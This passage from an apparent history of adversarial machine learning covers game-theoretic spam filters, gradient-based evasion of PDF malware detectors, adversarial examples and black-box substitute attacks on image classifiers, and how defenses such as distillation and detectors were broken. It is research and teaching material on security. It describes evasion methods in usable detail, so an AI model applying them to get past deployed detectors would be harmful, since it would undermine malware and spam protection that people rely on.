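Worst-case training assumes that the attacker wants to do the classifier as much harm as possible, but most attackers have other aims. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer pointed out in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (2012) that a fraudster's goal of profiting from stolen account details is not the exact opposite of an email provider's goal of catching spam without blocking legitimate mail. A provider that plans for the worst possible sender may give up accuracy to prevent attacks that nobody would attempt.

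Their model gives each side its own costs. One player is the learner, who chooses the weights w. The other stands for everyone who sends mail, honest or not, and can change each message from x to x′. Their costs are

learner: average loss from wrong decisions about x′ + (λ/2)‖w‖²

senders: average loss from blocked messages x′ + (μ/2) × average of ‖x′ − x‖²

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the original message and the altered one. A large μ means a large penalty for altering messages.

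Both players move at the same time, so neither sees the other's choice. The natural solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Dalvi and colleagues had left open how to compute one for their spam game. An equilibrium is a poor guide if the game has more than one, because the learner may prepare for one while the senders play another, and both can end up with arbitrarily high losses.

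Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, had announced conditions under which there is exactly one equilibrium. Christian Kanzow, a mathematician at the University of Würzburg, then found a flaw in the proof, which had assumed that the sum of two matrices must have a certain property because each of them had it. The three researchers published a corrected theorem in 2012. It requires smooth, convex loss functions with the same curvature for both players, and enough regularization. For the simplest version of their spam filter, with every message weighted equally, the second requirement is just

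λμ ≥ 1

If senders can alter their mail easily, so that μ is small, the learner must regularize more strongly. The condition is sufficient but perhaps not necessary. When Brückner and colleagues violated it by a factor of up to 4, their program still reached the same equilibrium from every starting point. With larger violations, some runs reached different equilibria or never settled.

They tested the method on four collections of email, of 75,000 to 170,000 messages each. In one experiment they trained filters on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages, then tested them on both unaltered mail and mail that the model's senders had altered to suit their interests. The scores below are F-measures, which combine the share of spam caught with the share of blocked mail that was spam, and a perfect filter scores 1.

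| Collection | Ordinary filter, unaltered mail | Ordinary filter, altered mail | Nash filter, unaltered mail | Nash filter, altered mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007, a public test collection | 0.980 | 0.955 | 0.979 | 0.961 |

Both filters here use logistic regression, another method that adds up weights. The Nash filter did better on altered mail in all four collections. On the provider's mail and the private mail, however, it lost more accuracy on unaltered messages than it gained on altered ones. The test also favored the Nash filter, because the simulated senders behaved exactly as its model assumed.

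In a second experiment, Brückner and colleagues used real changes in the mail, training filters on samples of the oldest messages and testing them on later ones, in 20 batches per collection. The Nash version of the support vector machine did significantly better than the ordinary one in 65 of the 80 comparisons and significantly worse in 2. They also tested a worst-case filter, based on the work of Globerson, Roweis and Teo, that allowed for the deletion of 25 words per spam message. It beat the ordinary support vector machine 20 times and lost to it 30 times, which supports the complaint that worst-case planning can be too pessimistic.

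This is good evidence that the Nash filters perform better when mail changes over months or years, especially with little training data. It is weaker evidence that they can withstand an attacker, because the spammers in these collections were responding to the filters in use at the time and could not respond to the filters in the experiment. The advantage also shrank as the training set grew, and one of the two training methods took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training.

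### Who moves first

In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) listed three conditions for relying on a Nash strategy: the adversary must also play it, the equilibrium must be unique, and the adversary must know nothing about the chosen filter. A spammer who can test messages against the filter violates the last condition. They therefore studied a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The learner in effect publishes the filter, and the senders then make whatever changes suit them best.

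The learner has to choose weights while predicting the senders' best response to every possible choice. Problems of this form are hard in general, even when all the formulas are linear. But if altering a message costs the senders (μ/2)‖x′ − x‖², calculus gives their best response:

x′ = x − (s/μ)w

where s is the rate at which the senders' loss rises with the score, measured at x′. Every message moves in a direction set by the weights, and the only unknown is how far it goes. Brückner and Scheffer used this to turn the game into a problem that standard software could handle, although it might find a good local solution instead of the best one.

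In the simplest case, the senders' loss is the score, so s is 1. Each score then falls by ‖w‖²/μ. If μ is 3, the spam message in the three-feature example drops from 3 to 0 under the weights (3, 0, 0), but only to 2 under the weights (1, 1, 1). A learner who moves first can anticipate this and spread the weight across the features.

Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, modelled a game in which the adversary moves first. They asked whether a detector would still be useful after both sides had finished adjusting. One of their examples is a program that looks for infected computers by counting the emails each one sends. If many uninfected computers send up to 100 messages a day, the attacker can avoid detection by sending about 100 from each infected machine, and sending fewer would only reduce the profit. The defender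 cannot lower the threshold without flagging too many legitimate users. Since neither side has a reason to change, the defender has to decide whether 100 spam messages a day from each infected machine is tolerable and, if it isn't, add another feature to the detector.

Their simulations showed that a feature that works well at first may be of little use in the long run. They also applied the model to online loans, where an applicant can falsely claim to own a home. Checking the claim makes lying harder, so the model can help a lender decide which claims are worth checking.

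Brückner and Scheffer objected that letting the adversary move first makes the learner's task too easy, because the learner sees the attack before responding. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues had a reasonable answer, that the defender chooses the features before the game begins and can readjust the classifier after seeing the attack. A model in which the learner moves first suits the release of a filter that spammers can probe, while one in which the adversary moves first suits retraining the filter on last week's spam.

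### What the defender has to know

All of these games assume that each side knows the other's costs. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, called this unrealistic in security, where opponents have no reason to share such information. The spam experiments also suggest that an opponent's costs are hard to estimate. Brückner and colleagues could choose the learner's own setting, λ, fairly well by testing on recent mail, but they could not choose μ, the senders' cost of changing a message, in this way. μ made almost no difference on the mail they used for tuning, although it mattered later. They settled on fixed values that had worked fairly well in general.

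Naveiro and colleagues proposed that the defender should treat the attacker's costs and beliefs as uncertain. The defender draws many possible attackers at random, computes the best attack for each, and counts how often each change occurs. For spam, this gives

P(sends x′) = sum of P(writes x) × P(changes x into x′) over every x that could become x′

Dalvi and colleagues had used almost the same sum, but they assumed complete knowledge of the spammer, so each change had a probability of either one or zero. Their filter therefore passed blatant spam, which a perfectly rational spammer would never send. If the defender allows for some spammers who don't disguise their messages, blatant spam keeps a positive probability and the filter can still block it. The defender still has to guess which attackers are likely, but a wrong guess should do less harm when it spreads the probability over many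 possibilities.

Worst-case training depends less on the attacker being rational, because its bound on the loss for the training examples holds for any permitted change, whatever the attacker's reason for making it. A Nash filter has no such guarantee, and the result can be arbitrarily bad for both sides if the attacker does not play the equilibrium strategy.

The cost functions are also open to criticism because researchers chose them partly to make the mathematics work. Brückner and colleagues replaced the usual hinge loss with a smoother function because their theorem needed one. Their cost function for altering a message assigns no higher cost to removing the link to the spammer's shop than to removing any other word. It also lets senders add half a word, which no real spammer can do, at a quarter of the cost of a whole one. Brückner and colleagues expected this freedom to make the filter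 more cautious than necessary, but less cautious than a worst-case filter.

Most later work on image classifiers dropped the attacker's payoffs and kept only a limit on how much the attacker could change the input. Researchers no longer had to guess what an attacker wanted, but they disagreed about whether the limit described any real attacker. The order of play from the 2011 game became standard, since a white-box attacker responds after seeing the finished model. Explicit payoffs returned in 2016 with research on strategic classification, which studies people, such as loan applicants, who change what they report once they know the rule used to judge them.

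## Adversarial examples in neural networks, 2013 to 2016

By 2012 researchers knew that a spammer could evade a linear filter by targeting the words with the largest weights. Some hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer, because an attacker could not use a list of weights to find out what to change. *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) presented what looked like good evidence for this. Its detector for malicious PDF files was a support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which scores a file by its similarity to stored training examples.

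To test it, they took the harmless file that the detector classified most confidently and copied all its features into 5,000 malicious ones. The detector missed 28 of the 5,000 before the attack and 30 afterward. The same attack cut a linear detector's accuracy to about 50 percent. They had no rigorous explanation but suspected the nonlinear transformation was too hard for an attacker to invert.

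Biggio and Roli recalled that this result made them wonder about an attack designed for nonlinear classifiers. The gradient of the score shows which features to change at each point, so the attacker doesn't need to invert anything. Šrndić, Laskov and four others joined them to try it.

### Gradient descent on malware

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, start with a malicious file x⁰ and a score g(x) that is positive for files the detector calls malicious and negative for the rest. The attacker tries to

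minimize g(x) − (λ/n) × [k(x, x₁) + … + k(x, xₙ)]

while keeping x within a distance d_max of x⁰. Here x₁ to xₙ are known harmless files, and k measures how similar x is to each of them. The attack takes a small step against the gradient of this whole expression, moves back to the boundary if the step went past d_max, and repeats until the gain is negligible. It aims for the lowest score it can reach, because a file that barely passes would fail again after a slight change in the detector's threshold.

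The second term steers the search toward regions where harmless files are common and the score is more reliable. Training does little to constrain the score g in regions with no training examples, so a search that follows g alone can get stuck where the score is flat and still positive. If the attacker is working on an imitation of the detector, the imitation and the original may also give different scores in such regions. A larger λ gives the second term more weight, but the attacker may then need to make more changes.

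Biggio and colleagues altered an image of a handwritten 3 until a linear support vector machine classified it as a 7. With λ, the weight the attack gave to resembling known 7s, set to zero, the altered image fooled the classifier but looked only slightly like a 7. With λ at 10, it looked like a mixture of the two digits.

The main experiments used PDF files, described by how often each of about 100 keywords appeared. Removing an object from a PDF can break the file, so the attacker could only add keywords. With detectors set to flag 0.5 percent of harmless files, 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to get past a linear support vector machine. The version with an RBF kernel withstood somewhat more additions, but it also failed as the number grew.

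Small neural networks with one hidden layer at first seemed much more robust. Their output passed through a sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the gradient contains the factor g(1 − g), where g is the output. This factor is 0.25 at an output of 0.5 but only about 0.0001 at 0.9999. For most malicious files, the score changed so little that plain gradient descent stopped almost immediately. The density term gave the search a direction to follow, and the attack then worked far more often. The networks had blocked one search method without being secure, and the same problem recurred in later defenses.

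Biggio and colleagues also tested an attacker who did not have a copy of the detector. This attacker collected 100 similar files, got the detector's labels for them, trained a surrogate classifier of the same type, and attacked the surrogate. Without the density term, the attack succeeded only slightly less often than it did with full knowledge of the detector.

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov applied the method to PDFrate, a detector that anyone could use online. PDFrate read a file's raw bytes from beginning to end, but PDF readers start at the end and jump to an index of the file's contents. Šrndić and Laskov inserted text in a gap that PDF readers skip, which changed PDFrate's measurements and left the malicious code working. PDFrate used 1,000 decision trees, which have no gradient, so the researchers trained a smooth substitute model to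 use in the gradient attack. They also tried copying the features of harmless files.

One study tested attacks on PDFrate, a detector of malicious PDFs, using 100 malicious files that the detector had scored at almost 100 percent. An attacker who knew only the features, and could control about a third of them, brought the median score down to about 33 percent. Also knowing the training data and the type of classifier brought it down to about 28 percent. PDFrate's designers had proposed training on simulated attacks, but this helped only if the real attack matched the simulated one. Otherwise, detection accuracy fell below 10 percent. PDFrate was a research system with well-documented features, so a commercial detector would probably have been harder to attack.

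### The smallest change that fools a network

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues wanted to understand what deep networks (neural networks with many layers) learn about images, not to study attackers. Researchers often interpreted a unit by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for what they had in common. Szegedy and colleagues found that the images collected for random combinations of units were just as easy to interpret, so single units did not seem to have a special meaning.

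They then asked how far an image had to change before the network's answer changed. Let x be an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, f the classifier and l a wrong label. They looked for the change r that would

minimize the length of r

subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r still between 0 and 1. This is the reverse of the PDF attack, which fixed the size of the change and pushed the score as low as possible. An exact solution is impractical for a deep network, so they minimized

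c × |r| + loss(x + r, l)

where the loss is small when the network gives the label l, and c controls how heavily the search penalizes large changes. They used L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients, and searched over c for a small change that still produced the wrong label.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) described a search for small changes to an image that would make a neural network mislabel it. The search succeeded for every image tried on every network. One of the networks was AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet object-recognition competition. AlexNet labeled a series of different photographs "ostrich" after they were altered, although they looked the same as the originals. Over 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.0065 per pixel (root mean square), less than 2 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital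 image. The paper named such inputs adversarial examples.

Random changes had far less effect. The classifier still got 51 percent of handwritten digits right when random noise made them almost unreadable to people. The changes found by the search were about a sixteenth as large and reduced accuracy to zero.

Szegedy and colleagues then tested whether the examples would fool other networks. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained separate networks on them. These are the error rates for examples built against one network:

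| Change to the image | Network attacked | Different layer sizes, same half | Same layer sizes, other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest successful change (average 0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Same change, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes caused few extra errors in the network trained on other data, which already misclassified about 2 percent of unaltered images. Larger changes caused many more errors, while random noise of the same size had almost no effect. The weakness therefore could not be just an accident of one training run or one sample of data. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets that are too improbable to turn up in a test set but are close to almost every image, much as rational numbers are close to every real number.

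"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) gave an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight main layers could magnify a change in its input. Multiplied together, these give a limit of about 790,000 times for the whole network. A large limit does not prove that adversarial examples exist, but a small enough one would rule them out, and the paper proposed penalizing large limits during training.

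### Many small changes in the same direction

Within a year, two of the same researchers had helped to replace the idea of pockets with a simpler one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that linear classifiers have adversarial examples too, so the complexity of deep networks could not be the whole cause. They blamed the networks for being too linear. As in the worst-case calculation for linear filters, small changes that follow the signs of the weights add up. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.1 let an attacker move the score by

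0.1 × 0.1 × 784 = 7.84

although no pixel changes by more than a tenth of its range. If the score is the natural logarithm of the odds, this multiplies the odds by about 2,500. Random changes mostly cancel out. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.1 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the score typically moves by only 0.1 × 0.1 × √784, or 0.28. The gap widens as images get larger, because the chosen change grows with the number of pixels and the random one only with its square root.

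Deep networks are not linear overall, but engineers build them from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that an attack designed for a linear model should therefore work on them as well. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by ε:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

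The fast gradient sign method, introduced in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014), changes every pixel of an image by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the network's error. In the paper's best-known example, a change of only 0.007 per pixel made a network classify a panda as a gibbon. For the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, the change was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change that large is easy to see, but the images are almost entirely ink and blank paper, and people can still read the digits. A simple linear classifier got 99.9 percent of the altered digits wrong. A maxout network, a type of neural network Goodfellow had helped develop, got 89.4 percent wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers.

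The method was cheap enough to use during training. Szegedy and colleagues had already improved a small network by training it on adversarial examples, but each example required a slow search. Goodfellow and colleagues minimized

½ × loss on the original image + ½ × loss on the attacked image

and made new attacks as the weights changed. In their first experiment, this adversarial training reduced the error on ordinary test images from 0.94 to 0.84 percent. With a larger network and a different rule for when to stop training, ordinary error averaged 0.78 percent, and error on attacked images fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training on random noise of the same size left the error on attacked images at 86 to 90 percent, as the calculation for linear scores would suggest.

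The fall to 17.9 percent was a large improvement, but it was measured against the same one-step attack that the network had trained on. Later tests of defenses showed that a stronger attack could do more damage. When the network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4 percent.

The linear explanation could also explain transfer. If the direction of a change matters more than the exact point it reaches, adversarial examples fill broad regions, and these regions overlap between models with similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all partly resemble one linear classifier. They tested this by giving a linear classifier the examples they had built against a maxout network. When both models were wrong, their outputs were the same wrong digit 84.6 percent of the time. For an RBF network, which behaves much less linearly, the figure was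 54.3 percent. This is decent evidence that linearity contributes to transfer, but Goodfellow and colleagues said it did not explain all the shared mistakes, and other researchers later proposed different explanations.

### Attacking through a substitute

Transfer meant that keeping a model's internals secret might not protect it. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who could send inputs to a remote classifier and see only the label it returned. The attack had five steps:

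1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Ask the target to label them.
3. Train a substitute network on these labels.
4. Make a new input from each existing one by moving it a small step in the direction given by the sign of the substitute's gradient for the target's label. Add the new inputs to the collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, then build adversarial examples against the substitute and send them to the target.

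An attacker cannot get labels for every possible image, and querying the target with random noise barely improved the substitute. Step 4 instead chooses inputs along directions in which the substitute's output changes, where more labels help locate the target's decision boundaries. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

Papernot and colleagues uploaded MNIST to MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers automatically for its customers, and received one that was about 95 percent accurate. A substitute model that started from 150 test images was only 81 percent accurate, but MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24 percent of the adversarial examples built on it with ε = 0.3. The figure was 78.72 percent for a substitute that started from 100 digits the researchers had drawn with a laptop trackpad. The substitute did not need to be good at reading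 digits as long as its decision boundaries were similar to those of MetaMind's classifier.

The same attack, with logistic regression as the substitute, also worked on classifiers trained by Amazon and Google. After 800 queries, Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19 percent of the altered digits and Google's misclassified 88.94 percent. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the approach to more pairs of models, including support vector machines and decision trees, and showed that the substitute did not have to be a neural network either.

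The percentages show how little access an attacker needed, but they are weaker evidence about the companies' own products, because the researchers had ordered the classifiers themselves for a simple standard task and allowed fairly large changes to the inputs. A company could also limit the number of queries, although an attacker could spread them over several accounts.

### Who discovered what

Papernot and colleagues called their attack "a considerable departure from previous work", in which attackers needed either the model's internals or their own collection of training data. They included the 2013 PDF attack in that previous work. Goodfellow and colleagues credited the discovery of adversarial examples to Szegedy and colleagues and did not cite the PDF attack. Szegedy and colleagues had cited no research on spam or malware.

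Biggio and Roli argued that deep learning researchers had independently rediscovered much of what security researchers already knew. The 2013 paper on malicious PDFs had used gradients to evade neural networks, taken repeated steps within a fixed limit, and attacked a surrogate in place of the real target. It appeared at a conference a few months before Szegedy and colleagues released their results. Biggio repeated the argument in an October 2025 keynote, under the heading "ML Security Did Not Start in 2014!"

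*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), a follow-up from the PDF researchers' group, says their attack went beyond earlier evasion methods, which covered linear classifiers and some others with simple boundaries, but not neural networks or most support vector machines. It also traces the gradient method to a 2002 technique by Polina Golland for interpreting such classifiers. Both discoveries in 2013 therefore drew on attempts to understand what a classifier had learned.

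Biggio and Roli have the stronger argument about the methods. Papernot and colleagues removed the need for a large dataset, but the surrogate in the earlier PDF attack had also needed only 100 files and had also learned from the target's outputs. The main advances by Papernot and colleagues were generating further inputs automatically and showing that the substitute could be a different kind of model from the target.

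Biggio and Roli overstate the 2013 result when they describe its digits as the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear classifiers. The classifier was linear, according to the 2013 paper, and the changes to the digits were easy to see. Szegedy and colleagues were the first to show that changes too small to notice could fool the best image classifiers of the day, and that some of the same changes worked on networks trained on entirely different images.

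### Why images attracted more attention than spam

When a spammer fools a word-counting filter by adding words to a message, anyone can see what was added and why it works. With the ostrich pictures, people could see no difference between an image the network classified correctly and the altered version it got wrong. Biggio and Roli reported that even Szegedy and colleagues had expected to find visible changes to the objects or their backgrounds.

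The result also contradicted the common assumption that a network that did well on new photographs would give nearly identical photographs the same label. Many researchers used a network's internal measurements to judge how similar two pictures would look to a person. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that these networks, which had just become famous for their accuracy, had not learned the concepts behind the labels. They compared the networks to a Potemkin village that looks convincing only from the expected viewpoint. This made adversarial examples interesting to people who weren't particularly concerned with security.

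Adversarial examples were also easy to study. A researcher needed only a public set of images, a trained network and a few lines of code, whereas an attack on a malware detector had to leave the malware working. By the end of 2017, Biggio and Roli had counted more than 150 papers on defenses and related questions from the previous two years.

They thought this origin had left the field with a bad habit. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change because they were measuring how unstable a network was, and many later researchers assumed that an attacker would do the same. But an attacker who can change an input more will usually do so, to make the wrong answer more certain and the attack more likely to transfer. In the 2013 experiments with digits, making the change about 60 percent larger had already raised the error rate on a network trained on other data from 5.9 to 43 percent.

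## Defenses for image classifiers and how they were broken, 2015 to 2026

Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, so a defense can appear to work just by making the gradient useless. This happened by accident in 2013, when the flat output of some small PDF detectors stopped plain gradient descent. It happened again with defensive distillation, the first defense for deep networks that seemed to stop nearly every attack.

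Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a method for compressing networks. A classifier's last step, called softmax, turns a score zᵢ for each class into a probability:

probability of class i = e^(zᵢ/T) / [ e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(z_N/T) ]

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Defensive distillation has four steps:

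1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image. A 7 that looks a bit like a 1 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design at the same temperature, using these probabilities as labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Papernot and colleagues hoped that the softer labels would make the network's output change less sharply around each image. Their attack, which changed a few pixels by a lot, succeeded on 95.89 percent of attempts against an ordinary network for MNIST digits, but only 0.45 percent against a distilled one. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color pictures of ten kinds of object, distillation cut the success rate from 87.89 to 5.11 percent. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*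 that the defense also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

That same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that a slightly modified attack succeeded on 96.4 percent of MNIST images. During training, the softmax formula divides every score by a temperature of 100, so the network learns to produce scores about 100 times as large. These stay large when the temperature returns to 1. If the top class leads the next one by 5 points in an ordinary network, the runner-up is 0.7 percent as likely. In the distilled network, the lead is 500 points and the ratio is about 10⁻²¹⁷. That is too small for a standard 32-bit number, so the computer stores zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, and the attack stops. Carlini and Wagner restored the gradient mainly by shrinking the scores before the softmax step.

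A month later they published a stronger attack that avoids the problem. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), the attacker picks a wrong class t and tries to

minimize ‖x′ − x‖² + c × max(highest score of any other class − score of t, −κ)

The formula uses the scores rather than the probabilities, so nothing rounds to zero. The attacker finds c by trial, and κ sets how far t's score must exceed those of the other classes. This attack, and versions of it for two other measures of distance, succeeded on every image tested, with or without distillation. Distillation raised the average distance needed on CIFAR-10 from 0.33 to 0.60, but a change of 0.60, spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 color values, shifts each value by less than 3 of the 255 brightness steps.

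Temperature had no effect on how much the new attack had to change an image. With the older attack, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 had cut the success rate from 91 to 0.5 percent, which looked like strong evidence that distillation worked. An attacker could also ignore the distilled network and build examples on an ordinary one. When Carlini and Wagner did this with κ set to 40, almost all the examples transferred to the distilled network. They recommended that anyone proposing a defense test it against transferred examples as well as direct attacks.

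### Ten detectors

Some researchers tried to detect and reject altered images instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six did much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about the detector. All ten failed against an attacker who knew everything about them. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

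One defense added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a network that classified the ten digits. It caught 98.5 percent of attacks built against the original ten-class network. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the eleven-class network directly, they succeeded on every image, with changes only 10 percent larger on average than those needed to fool the original. On CIFAR-10, the detector did poorly even against an attacker who didn't know about it, since it had to flag 40 percent of unaltered images to catch 70 percent of altered ones.

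Another detector was a separate network whose score D was positive for images it judged adversarial. To attack both networks together, Carlini and Wagner treated "adversarial" as an extra class with the score

(D + 1) × highest ordinary class score

This extra class has the highest score exactly when D is positive. The attacker can therefore use the usual attack to look for an image that scores highest on a wrong ordinary class, and any such image fools both networks. Carlini and Wagner warned that the most obvious formula often made a detector look much stronger than it was.

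Combining detectors didn't help much either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports successful attacks on several combinations, which were not significantly harder to fool than their individual parts.

### Obfuscated gradients

In 2018 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, accepted nine papers whose defenses were supposed to withstand a white-box attacker but came with no proof. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested all nine for *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means that the design of the defense leaves the attacker without a useful gradient. This happens in three ways:

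- Shattered gradients do not exist or are wrong, often because the defense includes a step such as rounding.
- Stochastic gradients vary from one run to the next because the defense makes random choices.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use, typically because the defense passes its input through a network many times.

The researchers found a way around each kind of defense. Rounding changes an image very little, so an attacker can run the defense normally but compute the gradient as if the rounding step had returned its input unchanged. If a defense makes random choices, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. If it repeats a computation, the attacker can rewrite the problem in variables that the repeated step doesn't change, or skip that step when computing the gradient.

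These are some of the results:

| Defense | How it works | Accuracy under its designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Replaces each brightness with a string of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Also trains on attacked images | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Compress the picture, or rebuild it from patches of unaltered ones | Over 60% | 0% |
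| Random resizing | Changes the picture's size and adds a random border | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the picture toward a more typical one | 46% | 9% |

A version of random resizing had just come second among the defenses in a contest at the 2017 NIPS conference. Its designers had called an attack that averaged over many random choices "computationally impossible".

Athalye and his coauthors completely defeated six of the seven defenses. They partly defeated the seventh, Defense-GAN, with an attack that worked 45 percent of the time.

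Some of the original papers contained warning signs. A black-box attack should never do better than a white-box one, but thermometer encoding kept 80 percent accuracy under its designers' white-box attack and only 67 percent on images built to fool a different network. It is also a warning sign if one large step works better than many small ones, or if an attacker allowed to change the image without limit still sometimes fails.

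The two defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and the new attacks did not push either below its claimed accuracy. One had a claimed accuracy of only about 16 percent against fairly small changes to the image, while the other was far more robust.

### Training against a repeated attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began with the goal and then looked for a method. The goal, called a min-max objective, was to minimize the maximum loss that any permitted change could cause, as Teo and colleagues had done for simpler classifiers. Mądry and colleagues approximated that maximum with a repeated attack:

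1. Start each image at a random point within ε of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, and change every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images, then go on to the next batch.

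The first four steps are called projected gradient descent, or PGD. For CIFAR-10, ε was 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, and the attack made seven changes of 2 each. The trained network correctly classified 87.3 percent of unaltered test images, 56.1 percent of those altered by a one-step attack, and 45.8 percent of those altered by a 20-step PGD attack.

A 20-step attack might still miss the worst change. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The attack ended in many different places, but with similar final losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Much worse points might still exist, but they would be rare and hard to find. The conjecture has held up fairly well, since *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* gives the method's accuracy as 44 percent on a later,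 tougher standard test.

They also found that training on one-step attacks could give false confidence in a network's robustness. When ε was large, the network learned to recognize the narrow set of images that such attacks produce and had no robustness against PGD. This casts doubt on the earlier result of Goodfellow and colleagues, who had trained and tested their network with the same one-step attack.

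Adversarial training with seven attack steps takes eight gradient computations for each update of the weights, instead of the one that ordinary training takes. It also needs larger networks, and some small ones trained this way learned only to give the same answer for every image. The large CIFAR-10 network lost accuracy on unaltered images, compared with the 95.2 percent it reached with ordinary training. A network trained against small changes to every pixel gets only limited protection against other kinds of change.

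### A guarantee from random noise

Adversarial training gives no proof that a classifier will withstand better attacks. Methods for proving robustness existed by 2019, but most could not handle networks large enough for ImageNet. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) improved on one that could, randomized smoothing, which builds a new classifier g from any existing classifier f. To classify a picture, g makes many copies, adds random Gaussian noise to each, runs f on them all and returns the most common answer.

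Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that f gives the most common answer, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No change to the picture can alter g's answer if its straight-line length is less than

R = (σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and f gives one answer for 90 percent of the noisy copies and a second answer for the other 10 percent, R is 0.64.

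The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Changing the picture by δ shifts its cloud of noisy copies by δ. Of all the classifiers that correctly label a share p_A of the original cloud, the one most vulnerable to this shift has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the picture. If δ is shorter than this distance, more than half the cloud stays on the correct side, so the majority answer stays the same. The proof assumes nothing about how f works, so it applies to networks of any size.

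On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 49 percent of test images against any change shorter than 0.5. The same classifier got 67 percent of unaltered images right. For changes of up to 3.0, they could guarantee a correct answer for only 12 percent.

A change of length 0.5 can alter one color value by half its range. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 color values in a typical ImageNet picture, it alters each by only about a third of one brightness step. The guarantee therefore covers much smaller changes than the budgets of 4 or 8 steps per pixel usual in adversarial training. Classifying a picture also takes many runs of the network, and because g estimates p_A from a sample, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that got larger guarantees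 by adding adversarial training, or covered other kinds of change by using other noise. It also describes several results showing limits on what smoothing can do.

### Better tests

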